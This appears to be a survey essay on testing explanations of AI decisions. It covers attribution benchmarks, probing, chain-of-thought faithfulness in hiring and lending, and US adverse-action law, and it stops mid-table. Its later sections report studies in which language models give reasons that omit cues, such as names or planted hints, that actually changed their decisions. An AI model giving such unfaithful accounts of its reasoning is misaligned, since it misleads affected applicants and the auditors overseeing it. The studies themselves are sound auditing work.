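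They trained 100 neural networks this way on photographs of similar bird species, with five kinds of artifact: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, almost all the credit should have gone to the part of the image that the artifact could alter. SHAP did best of five attribution methods, giving that part 69% of the credit on average. The part covered 40% of the image on average, so spreading credit at random would have given it 40%.

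The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when the model had classified an image by the watermark's absence. SHAP also attributed more importance to more visible watermarks, although people need the most help with artifacts they can't see.

A test on beer reviews produced a worse result. The researchers assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles, since nothing else in the reviews predicted the labels. Analysts sometimes explain such networks by their attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

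Models that first select a few words and then decide from those words alone did much better, usually selecting almost only articles. But when the articles in half of each review were unrelated to the label, these models often selected some of those too. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to "dry run" an explanation method on a model with a known criterion before applying it to the model they care about.

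### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who, unlike the researchers in the tests above, does not know which signal to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check whether a network relied on the added signal, they put it in images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the answer switched to the class trained with the signal. They classified a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

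The table compares each method's output with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
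| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag, even for networks that ignored it. In the dog photographs, the difference between networks that used the tag and those that ignored it was small, and the gradient method highlighted the tag more for networks that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Another method tested, TCAV, measures how a network's output responds to a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but the user has to suspect the right concept first.

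In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on a shortcut, people who weren't warned about shortcuts gave it a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, the median was 2 with TCAV and 3 with the other two types.

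In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and reached the milder conclusion that some methods may work.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods have done well on planted shortcuts. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The method identified three, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested classifiers that take both an image and a text. Its method flagged every case in which the classifier followed a planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the cases with a text shortcut. It also raised no false alarms, but the groups of test cases began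 with only 10 or 15 inputs each.

Comparison seems to help. *Which Modality Decides?* checks whether a classifier's reliance on image or text is unusual compared with a reference group of inputs. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compares classifiers trained with different amounts of a shortcut. The credit its method gave to real concepts fell along with the classifiers' accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue usually signals. If the model still predicts the signaled label unusually often, *UNMASK* tests the cue further with rewritten texts.

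The methods' developers obtained these results on shortcuts they had planted themselves. An independent comparison of older, widely used methods was much less favorable. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the images of each animal had one, so the watermark did not indicate which animal was shown. In the third, no training image had one.

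The first group of networks relied on the watermark. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 on new images with the same pattern to 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative. But for all three groups, five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

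The attributions resembled the output of an edge-detection filter that has no access to the network. When Clark and colleagues reversed the color coding so that dark pixels had high values, the watermark's importance fell below average for some methods. These findings undermine a well-known success story, in which an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark correlated with horses in that data set, but the method might have highlighted it even without that correlation.

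The attributions may be partly correct. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark affected their outputs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may also have learned to respond to it so as to subtract it from the animal underneath.

Other benchmarks reduce this doubt about what a trained model has learned. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies models whose formulas its designers chose, and calculates the correct attributions from those formulas. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) objects to benchmarks that give each input one correct importance for a whole data set, because an input's contribution can differ from case to case. It proposes intervening on the inputs to find each one's correct importance in each case.

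### Suppressor variables

Even when researchers know a model's formula, they can disagree about which inputs an explanation should name. Suppose a model has to estimate z from two inputs,

x1 = z + d and x2 = d,

where z and d are independent. The best model is x1 − x2, which recovers z exactly. The second input says nothing about z by itself, but it removes the unwanted part of the first. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the weights 1 and −1 make the two inputs look equally important, though only x1 carries information about z.

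*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its blood marker differs between them. A good diagnostic model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A doctor who learns that sex affected the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex.

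They therefore propose that an input should count as important in an explanation only if it is statistically associated with the target. To test methods against this standard, they generated images of 8 by 8 pixels in which only the left half contained information about the class. A second pattern, unrelated to the class, covered parts of both halves, so a linear classifier could use the right half to subtract it from the left. Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear surrogate around each case, scored about 0.6 at picking out the informative pixels, where guessing would score 0.5. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) later derived formulas showing that most of the methods they studied give a suppressor nonzero importance.

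The most successful methods on the images included one that measures the covariance between each input and the model's output. Because the output x1 − x2 equals z, the covariance is

- for x1: Cov(z + d, z) = Var(z)
- for x2: Cov(d, z) = 0

So this method gives the suppressor no importance.

For an investigator looking for the decision criterion, giving x2 zero importance is the error, because the formula uses x2. Changing x2 by one point changes the output by one point. Suppose a patient's marker is 5 and the normal level for her sex is 3, so her score is 2. If the clinic records the normal level as 0, her score rises to 5. An explanation that gave x2 no importance would not lead her to check the faulty entry.

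*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that suppressors make it unclear what "using a feature" means. If d itself changes in the world, both inputs change together and the output stays the same. Like the causal test for proxy discrimination, such a change tests more than the formula.

Haufe and colleagues are right that identifying an input a model uses does not show how the model uses it. They note that a hiring model with a nonzero weight on a protected attribute may be exploiting that attribute or removing its effect from other inputs. The car insurance model X − A, for example, subtracts group membership from the preference for red cars to remove the group's effect on that preference. An auditor could correctly report that this model uses group membership, but it would be wrong to infer that the model treats the group as more dangerous.

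Even in a readable model, where anyone can see a weight of −1 on x2, learning why the weight is there requires data on how the inputs relate to each other and to the target. Haufe and colleagues conclude that developers should state exactly which question an explanation method is meant to answer before testing whether its answers are correct.

### What a network represents and what it uses

A network that processes text has no separate input for gender or profession, so an investigator with access to the model may look for such concepts in its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations.

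A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested properties such as verb tense and whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Probes recovered these properties about equally well from networks whose task required them and from networks whose task did not. Similarly, a probe could predict home ownership from the lender's income entry with 95% accuracy even if the lender's decisions did not depend on home ownership.

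*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of use, which removes a property from the activations and measures how the network's behavior changes. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the test for a network that predicts the next word, it makes four checks:

1. The network contains the property.
2. Its predictions get worse when the property is gone.
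3. They get worse by more than when the same amount of random information is gone.
4. Putting the property back restores most of the performance.

The original removal procedure trains a probe, deletes the direction in the activations that the probe uses, and repeats. It can fail when the concept being removed is correlated with another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use a correlated concept even when the intended one predicts the label perfectly, because training favors a wide gap between the classes and using the correlated concept can widen it.

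For example, suppose each person's activations are two numbers, m for profession and p for gender, and a classifier decides only by whether m is positive. A probe for gender should find the direction (0, 1), but it finds (0.6, 0.8) because profession and gender are correlated. Deleting that direction distorts the activations of two people with the same profession as follows.

| Person | Activations (m, p) before | Amount along (0.6, 0.8) | Activations after | Decision |
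|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | changes from yes to no |
| Second | (1, −2) | −1.0 | (1.6, −1.2) | stays yes |

The classifier ignored gender before the deletion but treats these two people differently afterwards. An investigator who saw the decisions change would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender. Deleting a random direction as a control might not reveal the mistake, because a random direction in a large network would probably carry little information about profession.

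In Kumar, Tan and Sharma's experiments, the procedure removed more of the information needed for the main task as the correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. The 2025 study of amnesic probing replaces that procedure with two methods meant to remove the target more precisely. These should remove less of the other information, but the deleted direction may still encode more than one concept.

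Removing whole components has a similar problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) switched off the parts of GPT-2, an early language model, that were most useful for detecting a given linguistic property. It warns that performance may have dropped partly because those parts also carried other information.

In activation patching, the investigator copies the part of the activations that seems to represent a property from one input's run into another's, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal tests the effect of losing the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior. If the copied part also contains a correlated concept, patching transfers both.

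Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts more cleanly. They learn to rebuild a network's activations from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features switched off at any moment. *Feature Hedging* (2025) tested them on artificial activations built from known features. One feature was active 20% of the time when another was active and 10% of the time otherwise. When the penalty was weak and the autoencoder had too little room to represent both features, it mixed part of one into the other. A stronger penalty prevented this when the correlation was low enough, and an autoencoder with room for every feature learned them all correctly.

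Nobody knows the true number of features in a real language model, so an investigator cannot be sure that her autoencoder is wide enough. If a feature she has labeled "gender" also contains some of "profession", she repeats the error in the table when she switches it off.

### Measuring the effect of a concept

Another approach changes the concept in the input and leaves the network alone. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a yes/no concept C on a model f as

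E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)],

the difference in average output when someone sets C to "yes" and when they set it to "no" in the process that generates the inputs. An explanation method is accurate if its scores match these effects.

*CEBaB* (2022) applied the idea to restaurant reviews. People rewrote each review to change one of four concepts, and the resulting change in the model's output served as the correct answer. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that many popular methods did no better on this benchmark than a simple baseline that compares reviews with matching concepts. It also points out that a human edit only approximates what the review would have been if the concept had been different.

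To avoid this, Toker and colleagues wrote a complete causal model for each of three kinds of text: job applications, medical forum posts and interviews with nurses about violence at work. A language model turned each set of facts into a text. To change a fact, the researchers recalculated everything that depended on it and regenerated the text, keeping the writer's persona and the template the same.

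Researchers tested methods for explaining five classifiers. They measured the error in each method's estimated effects and how often the method correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Average error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the most similar text that has the other value (best version) | 0.34 | 74% |
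| Have a language model edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erase the concept from the activations (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Edits by a language model did best on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because the edits resembled the human edits that the benchmark treated as correct.

A concept effect still does not show which criterion a model uses. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience, so changing gender can change those too. A model that used only education and experience could therefore show an effect of gender. One small model trained on these data had an average sensitivity to gender of 0.361, close to the true effect of 0.369. This shows that it reproduced the pattern in the data, but not whether it responded to gender itself or to work experience. To find out, an investigator would have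 to change gender while keeping education, experience and everything else the same.

### Changing one variable at a time

Changing one variable while holding the others fixed is the strongest test of the criterion because correlations in the population can't affect the result. A single change in the output is enough to show influence in Tschantz's sense, and the investigator doesn't need a causal graph, a list of missing variables or an assumption about the formula's shape.

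Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence. If an entry matters in 1% of cases, a test of 100 randomly chosen pairs has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of missing its effect, and a test of 300 pairs has a 5% chance. A test can also miss an effect when one variable can substitute for another. If a lender approves anyone who has either a steady income or a home, changing one entry for an applicant with both leaves the approval in place, which could suggest that neither matters. The investigator has to start from applicants who have only one, or change both entries together.

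The altered case may also never occur in practice, like the unrealistic records that shuffling creates. For example, how Clark and colleagues' networks respond to their first watermark would not explain any decision about ordinary photographs.

Concepts in text are harder to isolate than entries on a form. Swapping the name on a résumé changes one signal of gender, but other signals, such as pronouns, clubs and the name of a women's college, may remain. Replacing the college would also change the applicant's education. Kumar, Tan and Sharma note that nobody knows the right way to edit the input for most sensitive concepts, so researchers turned to editing the model's activations.

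Editing activations avoids rewriting the text, but it can alter several concepts at once and leave the network in a state that no real input would produce. An investigator can look for side effects by checking whether the outputs of probes for other concepts change after the edit, though only for concepts she has thought of. In the two-number example, a check on profession would have revealed the error, because the first person's m fell from 1 to −0.32.

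## The reasons language models give for their decisions

An employer can screen job applicants by giving a language model the job description and each applicant's résumé and asking for a yes or no, with reasons before or after the answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Reasons written before the answer are called chain-of-thought reasoning, and developers have trained some models, called reasoning models, to write a great deal of it.

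A language model's written reasons are another of its outputs, so they can be wrong about how it reached its decision. For example, an applicant's name can affect the decision directly. It can also affect the decision through the reasoning, perhaps by leading the model to treat a long military career as a strength instead of a weakness. In both cases, the model can produce fluent reasons that never mention the name.

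Free text also contains many more possible proxies than a form does. A college, an address, a hobby or a turn of phrase can indicate race, sex or class even after the name is deleted. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, changing only a short section on community activities and interests. Language models identified the ethnic background that the section hinted at in 76% of cases. They always succeeded when the hints were obvious, and their success ranged from 9% to 69% when the hints were faintest. Although the activities could have served as a proxy for ethnicity, any common effect of a minority background on the models' suitability scores was below 0.13 points out of 100.

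### Changing a cue and reading the reasons

Investigators usually test written reasons by changing one cue in the input and checking whether the decision changes. If it does, they look for the cue in the stated reasons. If the reasons do not mention the cue, they omit part of the decision criterion.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Hase and Potts (2026) recount in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that this earlier work showed models interpreting evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seem fixed in advance. Many later tests plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Reasoning Models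 Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that reasoning often omits planted hints. It still described written reasoning as useful for spotting unwanted behavior, though not sufficient alone.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three small models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. This omission was almost universal for hints in metadata or hints given as black squares marking the suggested answer.

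### Swapping names on job applications

Economists have long tested human employers by sending out matching applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies this method to 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

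Only pairs with different answers provide evidence of a gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, the white name alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black name alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a difference. If b and c are the two counts, its statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186,

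far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or one in favor of Black names, up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the gap, but they tested only one model from 2023.

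The average gap understates how often the name mattered. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, but most of these differences canceled out. Some may reflect the spelling or familiarity of a name rather than race. Others may be noise, since the same input can produce different outputs and different explanations, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. An auditor can estimate the noise by submitting the same application twice.

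In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the other direction when they asked five models to estimate salaries. The models saw male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills, and their average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the male versions also used words like "decisive" where the female versions used words like "empathetic". On 300 résumés with identical wording apart from the name, title and pronouns, the male versions got higher estimates from three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the other differences in wording, themselves a proxy for sex, accounted for the rest.

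The models also wrote short recommendations, using more words for warmth and fewer for drive and competence in those for the female versions. Most of this difference came from adjectives the researchers had put into the résumés. A reader who compared the recommendations might therefore think the models were stereotyping by sex when they were largely repeating adjectives from the résumés.

Forcing a model to choose between two candidates can create a false gap between groups. Chen and Xiao found that when they forbade ties, models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, and minority candidates appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo candidates. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties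 and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects under study.

Some hiring tools don't use names or give written reasons, so researchers can't test them by swapping names or checking the reasons. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, whose models scored applicants on how they played online games. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. In 10.6% of the positions with enough data, the rate for Black applicants was significantly below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The games did not openly include demographic information, so some aspects of play probably correlated with race, but the disparities alone cannot show which ones.

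### Hiring decisions with realistic details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) carried out all three steps of the test on hiring decisions. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to signal race and sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps by race and sex were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

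The researchers then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, the job's location, a description of the company's culture from its careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These additions produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's culture description made little difference.

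The researchers found no mention of race or sex in any of the reasoning they checked. For three commercial models with significant gaps, they searched the reasoning for keywords and also had GPT-4o review it. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, more closely in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the name and pronouns, but the reasoning never acknowledged either.

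In one example, a model evaluated the same résumé under two names. The résumé described about 20 years of technical work, mostly in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, the model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview. Under the name Todd Baker, it rejected the candidate, with the explanation that his lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier. Both explanations listed similar strengths and raised concerns about the military background and the résumé's format. A reader who saw only one explanation could check every statement against the résumé without finding the problem, because the explanations differed in how much weight they gave the concerns. The two candidates differ in both race and sex, so the example can't show which mattered.

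A college could have a similar effect. The researchers removed names and listed each candidate as a member of a college alumni network. Some belonged to the network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others to the one at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Several models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also signal prestige or location, so this result alone does not establish that the models inferred race.

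Better evidence came from editing the models' activations. Using a separate set of artificial examples, Karvonen and Marks found the direction u, with length 1, that separated the average activations for two groups. They then changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u,

where v·u is the activation's position along u and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 3 and −1, b is 1, and the edit moves every activation to position 1 along u. They did this for race and sex at every layer of four open models.

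The edits reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. The race direction came from examples with explicit names or labels, yet the edits also reduced the gap between colleges. This supports the view that the models used the college partly as a proxy for race.

However, the edits may have changed more than race and sex. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it, a rise of 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But with two equally large groups, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower rate would add only 6 points to the overall rate. The remaining 7.5-point rise suggests that the edited directions also carried information about something else, or that the edit disturbed the model in other ways.

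### Finding cues that nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks chose which cues to test, and *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated that choice. A language model reads sample applications and proposes features that might affect the decision, then helps produce versions of each application with the feature added or removed. The method reports a feature if it significantly changes the decisions but the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the pairs of versions whose decisions differ. The standard of disclosure is lenient, because even a remark that a feature is irrelevant counts as citing it.

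The researchers tested seven models, all from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. These are some of the unmentioned effects they found.

| Model | Decision | Favored feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Job interview | Spanish language ability | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Job interview | Female applicant | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Signs of proficient English | 4.8 |
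| Gemma 3 27B | Loan | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Loan | Minority religion | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Admission | Female applicant | 4.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved a copy that differed only in a sentence about religion. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejected version and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one.

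About a third of the reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias without mentioning it in its reasoning. The method detected 85% of these planted biases.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic features far more often than the other models. One race-related feature came up in 67.5% of its responses and 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a response can mention a feature without giving it as a reason for the decision. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant, which doesn't show whether the background affected the result.

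A model's stated reasons can also include a proxy for the feature that changed the decision. If changing a male name to a female one turned a rejection into an acceptance, and the stated reasons included the applicant's warmth, the method would probably count sex as unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their check does not recognize such indirect references. An auditor would need to vary the name and the evidence of warmth separately to learn how each affected the decision.

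### Whether the omissions matter

Effects of three to five points are small enough that changing the cue would not change the decision for most applicants, so reasons that omit the cue may still adequately explain why they were accepted or rejected. But the tests check whether the reasons mention the cue in cases where the decision did change, and the applicants in those cases have the most use for the missing reason.

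Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A short text cannot describe everything a model computes, and reasoning that omits a hint can still contribute to the answer. When they replaced such reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. They also found that a hint can act partly through reasoning that never mentions it.

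They then generated many explanations for each question and measured how often at least one of them mentioned the hint. For the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly raised the rate for hidden metadata or black squares. A low rate per explanation could produce the 90%. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87^16), but someone who received a single explanation would usually not learn about the hint.

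Their distinction helps us judge whether reasoning plays any part in a model's answers, but it is less useful for defending reasoning as an explanation of a particular decision. Readers will take a list of qualifications as the grounds for a rejection. If a different name would have reversed the rejection, the list will mislead them, even if the qualifications also played a part.

Written reasoning may be more reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Karvonen and Marks suggest this may explain their results, since a model can easily judge a résumé first and find plausible reasons afterwards. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that hard tasks may require reasoning but note that the written reasoning may still omit something the model uses. A calculation could be necessary and correct even if the model chose which facts to put into it based on a cue it didn't mention.

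Asking for reasons can also change the decision. When Karvonen and Marks included Meta's culture description in the prompt and asked for only a yes or no, three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason first, but returned when they were also told to hire very selectively. So if an employer screens with one-word answers and asks for reasons only after a complaint, the explanation may describe a different decision process from the one used in screening.

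*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents the best evidence in favor of written reasons. It covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models tried to predict each model's answer for a similar case, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. The study measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

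(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, the result would be 25%. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the related case wrong. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Such failures were not especially common when sex, race or age changed. In income predictions, they were more common when education or occupation changed, which suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used relevant facts as well as sensitive ones.

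These cases contained short lists of named facts, and a model's reasons may be less informative about longer, messier inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) investigated unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations by editing the prompts. In one conversation, a user asked a small reasoning model to choose two shows for a story from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in 30 of 30 attempts, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30.

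There is no clear evidence that newer models disclose more. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than others, but that comparison used only one kind of hint, which tested whether models defer to a stated opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which did not plant hints, also found that reasoning models were more faithful, though not entirely so. On loan decisions, however, Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had the same number of unmentioned biases as a related model without reasoning training.

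### Training models to give truthful reasons

Hase and Potts trained models to disclose when planted hints influenced their answers. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the hint. Training rewarded reasoning that made this prediction correct, so the reasoning had to mention hints that changed the answer without attributing the answer to hints that had no effect.

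The predictions' score was the geometric mean of how often the second model detected a real influence and how often it correctly found none, so flagging every answer as influenced would score zero. Training raised the score by about 35 percentage points. The gains extended to hints that the models had not seen in training, but not to hints that argued against an answer. In a broader test, where a language model wrote related questions with no planted hint, training improved the predictions by only 2 points. The training also does not require the model to stop following the hints. A model might defer to the Stanford professor as much as before but be more likely to mention the professor in its reasoning.

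Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on explanations of their own unexpected behavior. They then gave each model moral disputes to judge, in which the user had added an opinion, and afterwards asked it why it had reached its verdict. The table shows how often the explanation cited the user's opinion.

| Model | Opinion had changed the verdict | Opinion matched the verdict the model gives anyway |
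|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% |

The smaller model learned to attribute its decisions to the user's opinion almost regardless of whether the opinion had affected them, while the larger model learned to distinguish these cases to some extent. Counting only how often each model cited the opinion would have favored the smaller one, so a test of whether stated reasons are true also needs cases in which the cue, here the user's opinion, had no effect.

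Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no to whether a specific edit would change their behavior. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that read the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data predicted a model's behavior as well as the model itself did. This suggests that the models had learned general patterns in their behavior and were not observing their own computation. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* interprets the advantage of self-written explanations as a sign of some self-knowledge.

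Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that translate the models' activations into words or labeled features, but it predicted the effects of edits no better than from the conversation alone. Although the tools' output usually included both the relevant cue and the behavior, output from one tool explicitly identified the cue as the cause of the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. An investigator with query access can instead make the edit and see what happens. A full investigation of one behavior, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

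## Legal duties to state the reasons for a decision

Someone who is refused a loan usually cannot change one entry on her application and rerun the lender's model. She gets a letter, and the law determines what it must state. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. Congress amended it in 1976 to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit.

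The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, sets out the details in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days to respond to a completed application. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender must state the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal, and saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

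The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this rule, requires the reasons to describe accurately "the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors in that system and may not leave out a principal one. So the lender who approves on steady income alone could not give home ownership as a reason, even though that reason would fit 95% of its decisions. The lender must state the actual criterion even if it looks odd. For example, if the age of an applicant's car lowered her score enough to be a principal reason, the letter must name it.

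When a person makes the decision, the reasons must come from the facts that person reviewed. Some lenders score an application first and then have an employee assess it. If the applicant passes the first stage and fails the second, the reasons must come from the second, even if both stages considered the same facts.

The letter doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without indicating whether she had lived at her address for too short or too long a time. A letter that named her zip code would also not show whether the lender had chosen zip code to stand in for race.

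### Two accepted methods that can give different reasons

A scoring system adds up points for each factor, so several factors usually contribute to a refusal. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal ones. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average, which can be the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average for all applicants.

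Suppose a lender has a pass mark of 100 and refuses an applicant who scores 90.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
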